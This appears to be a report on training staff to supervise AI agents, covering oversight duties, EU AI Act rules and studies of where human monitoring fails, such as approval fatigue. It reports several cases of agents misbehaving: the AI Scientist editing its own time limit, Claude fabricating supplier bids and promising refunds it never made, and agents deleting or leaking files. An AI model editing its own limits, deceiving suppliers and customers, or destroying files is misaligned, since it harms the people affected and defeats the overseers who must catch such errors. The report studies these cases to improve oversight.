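# Training people to supervise AI agents, and involving staff in the change

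## What it means to supervise an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps itself and acts through software tools. Developers have built agents for research, software engineering, robot control and customer service, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Agents make mistakes, some of which cost money or hurt people, so organisations that give them work put employees in charge of them. Such an employee is an operator, and all of an operator's work is oversight, which covers three duties. Monitoring means following an agent's actions or outputs to notice errors. Handling exceptions means dealing with cases that the agent cannot or should not finish alone. Ethical oversight means judging whether an action is acceptable to the people it affects, apart from whether it is technically correct.

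Pilots and control-room staff were supervising automatic systems long before AI agents existed, and much of what researchers know about the work comes from them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do, the more its operators lose their own skills and grasp of the situation, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act now require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, so who does this work and how they learn it are now practical questions.

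### How a goal becomes an action

An AI agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts its plan and repeats this loop until it finishes or needs a person, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the loop with receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses an expense category and submits the claim through the company's system. The system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't have the amount of the cap or the other rules that apply, so it may pause and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. If the employee agrees, it reads the policy, changes its plan and carries on, even though nobody scripted the step of fetching the policy.

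Four components produce this behaviour: the model, which does the reasoning; a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it; the tools it can use, such as email or the expense system; and the environment, meaning the files, websites and systems within its reach. Each can also be used to limit the agent. For example, a harness can forbid the agent to submit any claim without confirmation, and an agent with no access to the expense system can read a receipt but cannot file a claim.

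Definitions vary, and the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "agentic AI" to mean several coordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue it over longer periods. For the operator, this differs from a single agent mainly in degree, because more agents mean more hand-overs where information can get lost.

The loop matters to the operator because delegating a task to an agent also hands over decisions about how to do it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes a "goal-plan-execution gap": the agent can misread the goal, make a poor plan for a goal it has read correctly, or depart from a good plan while carrying it out. One of its examples is the AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When an experiment exceeded the time limit set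 by testers, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of trying to make the experiment faster. A person who saw only the finished experiment would have had no reason to object.

### Where a person can step in

Passi and Singh divide oversight into steering before the run, real-time monitoring during it and auditing afterwards. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, arrived at nearly the same division from interviews with 17 experienced software developers, except that they split the first stage into fixed limits and joint planning. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Passi worked on both studies and the interviewers asked people directly what they did before, during and after a run. The division is still a useful way to sort the options.

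Supervision starts with setting limits, which means deciding what the agent may access, spend and do without asking. One developer in the interviews kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly improved a file of standing instructions about the project, while a third had never changed the default settings. Some people also work through the plan with the agent and correct it before the agent acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) counts all this as real oversight because the person still influences what the system does by shaping the conditions under which it acts. But rules written in advance cover only the failures somebody foresaw. Adding more rules helps until the person is spelling out the whole job and could just as easily do it themselves. In a company, the operator may also have no control over the settings. One interviewee used an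 agent that another team had integrated and did not know who had chosen the model.

Once the agent is running, a person can approve its actions one by one, watch the record of what it does, or interrupt it. Approving every action soon becomes impractical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is, and relaxing approval requirements as the agent proves reliable. Users seem to move in that direction without being advised to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted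 it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic thinks people stop checking each step and start watching for trouble. That may be right, but counting interruptions doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments or how much they missed. The interviews suggest otherwise. Most of those 17 developers rarely watched an agent work, and they skimmed when they did. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the developers gave their agents small, quick tasks and relied on checking the result. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft and all were practised users, so they are a poor guide to what a new operator would do.

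Approval gives a person control over an irreversible action only if the agent asks before acting. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls asking afterwards "notification rather than control". Anthropic sampled nearly a million agent actions and, using its own model to judge them, found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where a user can usually undo a change. The share would presumably be far higher for an agent that deals with customers all day, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

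People most often supervise an agent by auditing its work afterwards. The operator has the finished output and sometimes a record of how the agent produced it. An audit comes too late to prevent mistakes, and the record may be very long. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages before reaching an answer, and the log was 7,230 words long.

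### One case for each duty

Supervisors can carry out the same duty at different moments. For example, they can monitor an agent while it runs or by reading its output the next morning.

Supervising an agent includes checking its method, even when its results look right. The clearest case comes from a biology laboratory, where researchers filmed fruit flies while a small light switched on and off, then asked an agent to compare how fast the flies moved in the two conditions. The proper method is to average the speeds for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's figures fell within the tolerance the researchers had set, and anyone checking only the figures would have passed them. The researchers found the error by following the agent's steps. With a different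 fly, the same procedure could have given a badly wrong answer.

Exceptions can arise even when the agent has made no mistake. Meta's assistant Muse can phone American businesses to book appointments or get quotes. Shivam, in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, relays a Reuters account of internal Meta posts, in which one employee reported that an insurance company repeatedly hung up when it recognised an AI caller. Better planning by the agent would hardly have helped. In a test among its own employees, Meta let Muse pass such requests to trained people, who placed the call and finished the job. A Meta vice-president said the human callers succeeded 95 to 98% of the time in tests, and the AI alone succeeded less often.

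Muse handed the case over, but other exceptions go unreported. The expense agent reports an exception when it stops to ask about the hotel cap. An agent that guessed the cap, altered the claim and resubmitted it would have met the same exception without reporting it. The operator is also responsible for finding unreported exceptions, which depends on monitoring.

Ethical oversight includes checking how an agent reached its result, as well as the result itself. In Vending-Bench, a simulation run by the company Andon Labs, a model manages a vending machine business for a year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182, but fabricated supplier bids along the way. A real supplier would object to bargaining against an invented offer, and an operator who looked only at the balance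 would miss the fabrication. The simulation harmed no actual suppliers, but agents have misled real people as well. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in an earlier trial with a real shop, Claude promised customers refunds that it never processed.

### How supervision goes wrong

All three duties depend on a person's willingness to doubt a system that is usually right. People can fail to do this in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, so an operator who checks a very reliable agent only now and then may be behaving sensibly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, finds that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once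 and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

People who rely on an automated system can make two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out, and a commission error is following a wrong recommendation from the system. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulator, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. Even so, on average they missed 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

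Students who had the aid gave about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the rest, so the aid did more good than harm overall. Automation bias is still a concern when automation helps, because there may be no one to catch the errors that remain.

### An invented refund desk

In this invented example, a company has an AI agent decide 1,000 refund requests a day. The agent gets 20 of them wrong, paying some customers who have no claim and refusing others who do. Eight people who used to decide claims now supervise it. Each can review 60 cases a day, so the team checks 480 decisions and the other 520 go out without human review.

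If the team picks its cases at random, the 480 will contain an average of 9.6 of the 20 wrong decisions each day. The other 10.4 will get through even if no operator makes a mistake. Each operator will see about 1.2 wrong decisions among 60 cases, and on roughly three days in ten will see none. The job is dull, and operators can easily conclude that the agent is always right.

The company could set a limit in advance by forbidding the agent to pay out more than a certain sum without approval. A supervisor can halt the agent after noticing a sudden run of refusals, and can audit its work by reviewing finished cases each day. When two former partners both claim the same refund, the supervisor has an exception to handle. Refusing someone who missed the deadline while in hospital may follow the rules, but it still calls for ethical judgement.

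Operators can make omission and commission errors when they supervise an agent. An omission error can occur when the agent marks uncertain cases and the operator reads only those closely, so a wrong refusal without a mark goes unnoticed. An operator makes a commission error by, for example, confirming the agent's recommendation to refuse a case for lack of a receipt without opening the attachment that contains it.

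The eight are useful as operators because they have decided refunds themselves and know what a good decision looks like. Any training the company offers asks them to help the system that replaced their old job succeed, and they may resent this. If they do, they can review 60 cases a day without looking properly at any of them, and the count of reviewed cases will be the same. It therefore makes sense to consider training together with participation, meaning staff influence over how the change happens. Their knowledge may also not last by itself. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues were already finding code harder to check because they had not written it, and a claims clerk who no longer decides claims could have the same difficulty.

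## What an operator must know and be allowed to do

The eight refund clerks can tell a good decision from a bad one, which is probably the slowest part of the job to teach. But they could not supervise the agent if their screens showed only its verdicts, or if only a manager could reverse a refusal. Competence for oversight is a person's ability, in a particular job and with a particular agent, to notice that the agent has done something wrong or unacceptable, choose a response and carry it out. Using that ability depends on the authority, time and software that come with the job.

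### The conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) concluded that a human supervisor must meet four conditions to reduce the risk from an AI system. Causal power means being able to change what the system does or what follows from it. Supervisors lack it if they can only watch, if their stop button doesn't work, or if nobody considers their objections. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it. Self-control means being able to decide on an action and go through with it. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. A racist who supervises a university's admissions system could meet the other three conditions and still use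 the position to disadvantage applicants of colour.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. A competent person knows what to do and can do it, which makes every condition easier to meet but guarantees none of them. They also argue that power, knowledge and self-control make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so a company that withholds them cannot fairly blame the operator. They did not test this conceptual work on actual supervisors, and they leave open how much of each condition is enough in a given workplace.

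Passi and Singh name four components of effective oversight. Knowledge means understanding what the agent can do, how it fails and what its controls do. Observation covers the agent's output and the steps, assumptions and tools behind it. Control means limiting the agent's tools, data and permissions, and intervention means pausing, correcting or rolling back its work in time. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button doesn't help an operator who cannot tell when to press it. In the products they examined, builders tended to provide the button but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did.

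The two lists overlap a good deal. Knowledge and observation together amount to epistemic access, and control and intervention amount to causal power. Passi and Singh's list is more useful for planning a course because it separates knowledge, which a teacher can supply, from observation, which depends on the software. But it leaves out the operator's state of mind. A refund operator who understands the agent, has its full record on screen and can reverse any decision has everything on Passi and Singh's list. She still lacks self-control if she is on her fifty-fifth case and has stopped taking anything in, and her intentions do not fit the job if she resents the agent and confirms whatever it decides.

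### What a course cannot supply

Sterz and colleagues think training could in principle help with all four of their conditions. This seems too optimistic about causal power. A course can show the refund operators how to reverse a decision quickly, but only the company can permit them to. Passi and Singh want companies to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials, order a rerun, inspect its records or contest an output before anyone relies on it.

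Authority may also affect how much operators feel they understand. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised a system and a drone crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less like a cause of the crash, than participants who had one. The finding doesn't show that they supervised less well, but a company that trains its staff and then gives them no real decisions to make may be wasting part of the training.

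An operator needs enough time for each case. If she reviews 60 refund cases in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each. If the company raises the target to 120, she has four, and can no longer follow an instruction to open every attachment. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to both knowledge and power, since an operator may run out of time to understand a warning or to act on it. Passi and Singh say companies should treat oversight as part of the work instead of adding it informally to a full workload.

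An operator can see only what the software shows. Passi and Singh suggest that an expert on a high-stakes task probably needs detailed records of the agent's actions, while a novice may need alerts and simple summaries. But an operator who works from alerts depends on the software to flag problems, and that dependence causes omission errors. Training can at least teach novices to check some cases that have no alert.

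Training can improve self-control and intentions to some extent, by teaching people to notice sooner when their attention is slipping and by explaining what the job is for. The job itself probably matters more. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and theories of what makes work satisfying, links self-control to a stimulating task and some autonomy. According to the paper, designers cannot stop a person with conflicting interests from supervising badly, but satisfying work may make good intentions more likely. Some conflicts are part of the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfair rankings by the AI system. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker, these duties conflict, and training cannot resolve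 that.

### AI literacy, tool training and oversight training

"AI training" can mean courses that teach different things. AI literacy is general knowledge of what AI systems can do, where they fail and how to use them. A clerk who has it knows that a model can misread a receipt or invent a rule. Tool training teaches staff to use one product. For a refund agent, this covers where the agent keeps its records, how to sort cases and which button reverses a refusal. Oversight training is practice in judging a particular agent's work on a particular job, with feedback on what the trainee missed.

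Someone can know a lot about language models and every menu in the refund software, and still approve a wrong refusal. In one trial, physicians who had all taken a course on AI still made worse diagnoses when a language model gave them wrong advice. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, a law firm's summary of official guidance, explains that high-risk uses such as recruitment and health care call for fuller, context-specific training, and that user manuals are unlikely to be enough. The guidance itself, the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, explains the law as it stood before July 2026.

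A course for the refund desk could cover the following. A planted error is a mistake the trainer has inserted into the agent's output.

| Duty | Knowledge | Practised skill | Authority required | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | What evidence the agent uses; which cases it tends to get wrong; what its "uncertain" mark fails to cover | Opening the evidence and deciding a case before reading the agent's verdict; noticing a run of similar mistakes | To see the full record, reverse a decision and pause the agent | Review a normal day's batch containing planted errors; count the misses and the sound decisions wrongly reversed |
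| Handling exceptions | Which cases the agent should hand over; what it may already have done or promised; who can decide what | Reconstructing a half-finished case, settling it without the agent and explaining the result to the customer | To pay up to a stated sum, extend a deadline and call in a specialist | Finish several interrupted cases against the clock, including one that the agent did not report |
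| Ethical oversight | Company policy on hardship; the law on discrimination; who else a decision affects | Recognising when a decision follows the rules but is unacceptable, and giving reasons | To depart from a rule in a single case and to ask for a change in the rule | Judge cases in which the agent applied the rules correctly; compare the verdicts and reasons with those of experienced staff and customers |

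This proposal is built from the conditions above, and nobody has tried it as a package. Operators need the powers in the authority column before training starts. If they learn to depart from a rule in a hardship case and then find that the software blocks them, they will have learned only that the company is not serious about letting them use their judgment.

The monitoring test counts wrong reversals because an operator who reversed every decision would catch every planted error. The test also needs more errors than real work provides. An operator at the refund desk sees about 1.2 wrong decisions a day, so seeing 30 would take around 25 working days. A practice batch can contain 30 at once, but trainees may then expect errors to be common and become less careful when real work has fewer.

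The ethical test has no standard answer key because experienced staff and customers will disagree about some cases. Those cases are worth discussing rather than scoring.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general AI literacy and for the competence of people who supervise high-risk systems, and the two sets now apply from different dates. In the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" is an organisation or person that uses one for work. The Act uses "operator" for providers, deployers, importers and distributors, not for the employee at the screen.

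The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation in force since 27 July, rewrote the literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the change. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff who work with AI systems. Now they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. They must still consider what their staff already know, where the system will be used and whom it will affect.

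A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, meaning a company must make an effort but need not achieve a result. The duty is still compulsory, and national market surveillance authorities enforce it, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the change as pragmatic. The duty is a weak way to improve oversight, since a company could arguably comply by running a sensible course from which some staff learn very little.

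Articles 14 and 26 are stricter but cover only high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to build the system so that the people who supervise it can, "as appropriate and proportionate", understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Because the article requires authority as well as training, a training certificate alone would not satisfy it. The Act does not define "necessary" or mention time for oversight, although "support" could include it.

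In 2024, Sterz and colleagues called the list in Article 14 of the Act a loose collection. It puts a concrete stop button alongside the vague term "understand", and it covers the system's output but not its input, which an operator often needs to check first. They also found little in it about fitting intentions, because the law regulates what people do, not what they want. The July amendments did not change the list's wording.

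The EU has postponed Articles 14 and 26 of its AI Act. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education and biometrics. They will apply from 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, to AI in certain products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts and toys. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

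An agent that filters job applications will therefore need competent supervisors by law from December 2027. A shop's refund agent would normally fall outside the high-risk list, so the shop would have only the literacy duty and its own judgement to guide it. Employers who bring a high-risk system into the workplace will also have to inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be "subject to" it. This clearly covers staff whom the system evaluates, but it is less clear whether it covers staff who supervise it. The article does not mention asking workers or their representatives for their opinion.

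### Supervising an agent that does the job better

Companies often adopt an agent because it makes fewer mistakes than their staff, and then put the same staff in charge of catching its mistakes. Sterz and colleagues discuss critics of human oversight who find this ironic. If the agent is more accurate than the operator and she substitutes her own judgement every time they disagree, the results will be no more accurate than her own. She improves on the agent's results only if she can pick out the cases where it is wrong and she is right.

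*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured on how many questions people are right and an AI model is wrong. More than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered questions on specialist knowledge, checkable facts, long texts and detecting deception. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of the human participants was right 49.9% of the time. The humans were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Someone who knew exactly which questions those were could have raised accuracy to about 78% by using the human answers for them.

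Nobody knows that in advance, so the researchers used confidence to decide whose answer should count. Their best rule reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points better than the model alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's stated confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong, and on the deception questions it gave no indication of whether the answer was correct.

They then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 such test questions, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Seeing the suggestions improved people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. People mostly adopted good answers and seldom caught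 bad ones, so the overall gain doesn't show successful supervision. They also tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

This sample is too small to prove that the second gain was zero. The participants were also lay people, and a claims clerk judging refunds knows much more about the task than they did about graduate-level science. But far stronger models than GPT-5-mini now exist, so the gap between model and layperson on general questions has probably grown. Other ways of dividing the work have done better on some tasks. Sterz and colleagues cite work in which a system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a known probability, and a person has to choose from the set. That can raise accuracy, but the person cannot reject the whole set, which an operator needs to be able to do when they suspect that the agent has misunderstood the case.

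### Checks that remain possible

An operator can do some checks without being as skilled as the agent. The easiest is checking whether the agent stayed within its limits. When the AI Scientist tried to edit the code that set its time limit, a person who could see the edit could have objected without any scientific training.

Another way to check an agent's work is to compare it with something the operator knows must be true. Passi and Singh describe an agent that had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air at each moment. Ryo, the lead researcher, first plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something went wrong before the labelling started. Ryo could check this at a glance, without following the agent's code.

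Such checks find large errors more readily than small ones. The same task used two programming languages, one that counts from zero and one that counts from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting shifts every label by one video frame. The code runs, the legs still alternate and the plot looks plausible, but the labels may be on the wrong moments. To find that error, somebody has to know it is possible and look for it.

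Operators can also check the evidence directly. Xu and colleagues noticed that people did well on factual questions that a single search could answer, while the model was good at those that needed several steps. Opening an attachment to see whether it contains a receipt is a similarly simple check, and it does not get harder when the agent is much more capable.

It is less certain that people are better at spotting manipulation. In one of the deception sets, Xu and colleagues found that people tended to catch social manipulation and the model tended to catch technical threats. The people scored 83.3% and the model 81.7%, a difference of one question out of 60. The more useful finding is that they made different mistakes, which is a reason to have both check.

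The operator should not let the agent decide what to check. In another part of the experiment, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, fell by almost 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, and did not improve on any of the three deception sets. There, the smaller questions covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, which was what needed checking. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards is no safer, since Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

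Some errors will escape all of these checks, and the operator's knowledge may fade once the agent does the daily work. If nobody on the refund desk can judge whether the agent has read a foreign-language contract correctly, an operator's approval doesn't make the decision any safer. The company should send such cases to someone who reads the language, or not let the agent decide them.

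## How monitoring fails

An operator can know what a wrong refund looks like, have the power to reverse it and still let it through. A mostly reliable agent rarely makes errors, so her attention drifts, and its output arrives faster than she can read it. Approving is nearly always right, and after enough repetitions she may do it without looking.

### Rare errors and drifting attention

The rarer something is, the larger the share of it that people miss. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reproduced it in experiments with people labelling examples. In one experiment, 10% of the items were targets, and participants missed more than half of them. Combining several people's answers usually reduces mistakes, but it did not reduce the misses here, because when most people overlook a target, the combined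 answer is wrong too. The refund agent's errors are rarer still, at 2% of cases, so if the company puts a second operator on each case, it should let a single objection stop a decision instead of following the majority.

People also get worse at spotting errors the longer they keep watch. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes this effect, called the vigilance decrement, as well documented. An operator who would catch a wrong refusal at nine in the morning may miss the same one at four in the afternoon.

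People don't always notice that they have stopped checking an AI's work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking. Some had deliberately checked less because little was at stake, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist, but operators get no such warning when an agent's mistakes look like good work.

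### More output than anyone can read

Software developers were among the first to supervise agents all day, so most of the evidence comes from them. They submit work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges them into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company through a mandate to double output with AI. Pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times their earlier level. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company had at least as many reviewers as before, but they had much more to review.

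Agents can reduce people's total work and still leave them with the harder part. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 83% said that agents reduced their workload. But half of all respondents reported a lower workload and also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Reading code they had not written ranked highest, at 59%, followed by tracking changes across files and sessions, at 58%. In interviews with Dhanorkar and colleagues, some developers said they felt they had to review everything again each time an agent fixed a fault, in case the agent had changed something else.

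### Approval as a habit

Approval fatigue occurs when an agent asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. It is a form of habituation, the weakening of a response through repetition.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Plans come up less often and show what the agent intends to do, which gives people something to judge.

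The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic filter, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was arguing for its own product, and the testers were working on a project that was not theirs, so they had less to lose than people protecting their own files. Even so, the command was equally dangerous whenever it appeared, so the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain as good judgement.

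People's own accounts of their monitoring are somewhat more favourable. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people who have stopped paying attention are badly placed to report it. Salerno and colleagues also warn software makers against treating a long run of approvals as a sign of what the user wants, since the user may just have been tired or in a hurry.

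*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents destroying, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. The user's review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often after tiring of its requests for approval. In 31, the request did not tell the user what would happen. For example, a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

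The same reports show that much is outside the operator's control. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 cases and weak guardrails in the surrounding software to 218, with many cases counted under both. Where the reports made it clear, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, 10% noticed later and 8% had not noticed. These figures overstate how often users notice harm, because people seldom report damage they have not seen. Noticing often did not help, since 40% of the losses whose outcome was known could not be recovered.

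### Shortcuts in place of checking

People who can't check everything look for something quicker to check. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four such shortcuts. Developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the output and the agent's summaries for anything odd. And when they knew little about a subject, they trusted the agent. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, decided it "looked legit", and shipped it. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

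Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is fair, since nobody can read everything and a failed test is a quick way to find a fault. But all four shortcuts fail to catch errors that leave the plan, the tests and the summary looking normal.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested this kind of error in a controlled study. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes defective code that passed all the automatic checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were highly confident when they did. The researchers also recorded where people looked and what they did, to see how they missed the defects. Some ran general checks unrelated to the defect, some never produced any evidence that could have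 exposed it, and some had the evidence but misread it.

An agent's record of its steps is supposed to help people supervise it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm using a web-browsing agent. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Half of those participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct figure.

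The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. With a flow chart of the steps, participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers. With a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%. The comparison is rough because each design came with different questions, but participants' explanations are consistent with this result. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, but a sensible list of steps doesn't show that the agent carried out each step properly.

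Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the checklist into a new screen, linked each item to the evidence, and compared it with the old screen. Each of the twelve participants judged four answers on each screen, two of them wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the old screen and 77% with the new one. The averages in the paper imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers on each screen, and that the whole gain came from two fewer rejections of correct answers. Participants found errors faster with the new screen, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 on the old screen. With so few participants, the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the results are a reason not to judge a screen by how confident its users feel.

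### Earned trust and complacency

Checking less can be reasonable when an agent becomes more reliable. Suppose the refund agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, or from 20 wrong decisions a day to five. Suppose also that a check takes an operator eight minutes, which costs about €4 at €30 an hour, and that she catches 80% of errors. At the old error rate, a check pays for itself if a wrong decision costs more than €250. At the new rate, the threshold is €1,000. The company could reasonably stop checking most small claims and keep checking the large ones. Reducing checks in line with good evidence of the agent's reliability is earned trust, and reducing them further is complacency.

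An operator's own experience is poor evidence of an agent's reliability, because the number of errors she finds depends on both how many the agent makes and how many she catches. At an error rate of 2%, the 480 cases that the team checks each day contain 9.6 errors on average, and a team that catches a quarter of them finds 2.4. At an error rate of 0.5%, a team that catches every error also finds 2.4. The team can't tell these situations apart by the number of errors it finds, so a team that has stopped checking carefully will conclude that the agent has improved.

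Almost a third of the people surveyed by Salerno and colleagues monitor an agent less closely once it has performed reliably several times, but a short run of good results is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that gets one case in ten wrong still has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. If no errors are found in 300 randomly chosen cases, an error rate above 1% is unlikely, provided that the checker would have caught any errors. If the checker catches only a quarter of errors, the same result is compatible with an error rate of almost 4%.

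To tell earned trust from complacency, a company needs an error rate that does not come from the operators' ordinary reviews. It can have experienced staff decide a random sample of finished cases again without seeing the agent's verdict. It can also plant errors to measure what share the operators catch, and whether that share falls over the months. Where operators have cut back on checking matters too. They are probably using judgement if they skip small claims but still open every attachment on large ones, and probably not if they speed up equally on everything. Finally, the company can track whether operators check more after an update makes the agent worse. If they don't, they were no longer responding to the agent's performance.

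A study that found experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often than beginners also compared simple and complex tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, some form of human oversight covered 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If people matched their checking to difficulty, the share should be higher on complex tasks, although a long task also contains many trivial steps. Like most data on ordinary use of agents, these figures don't show how many errors got through.

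### Why code reviewers approve more

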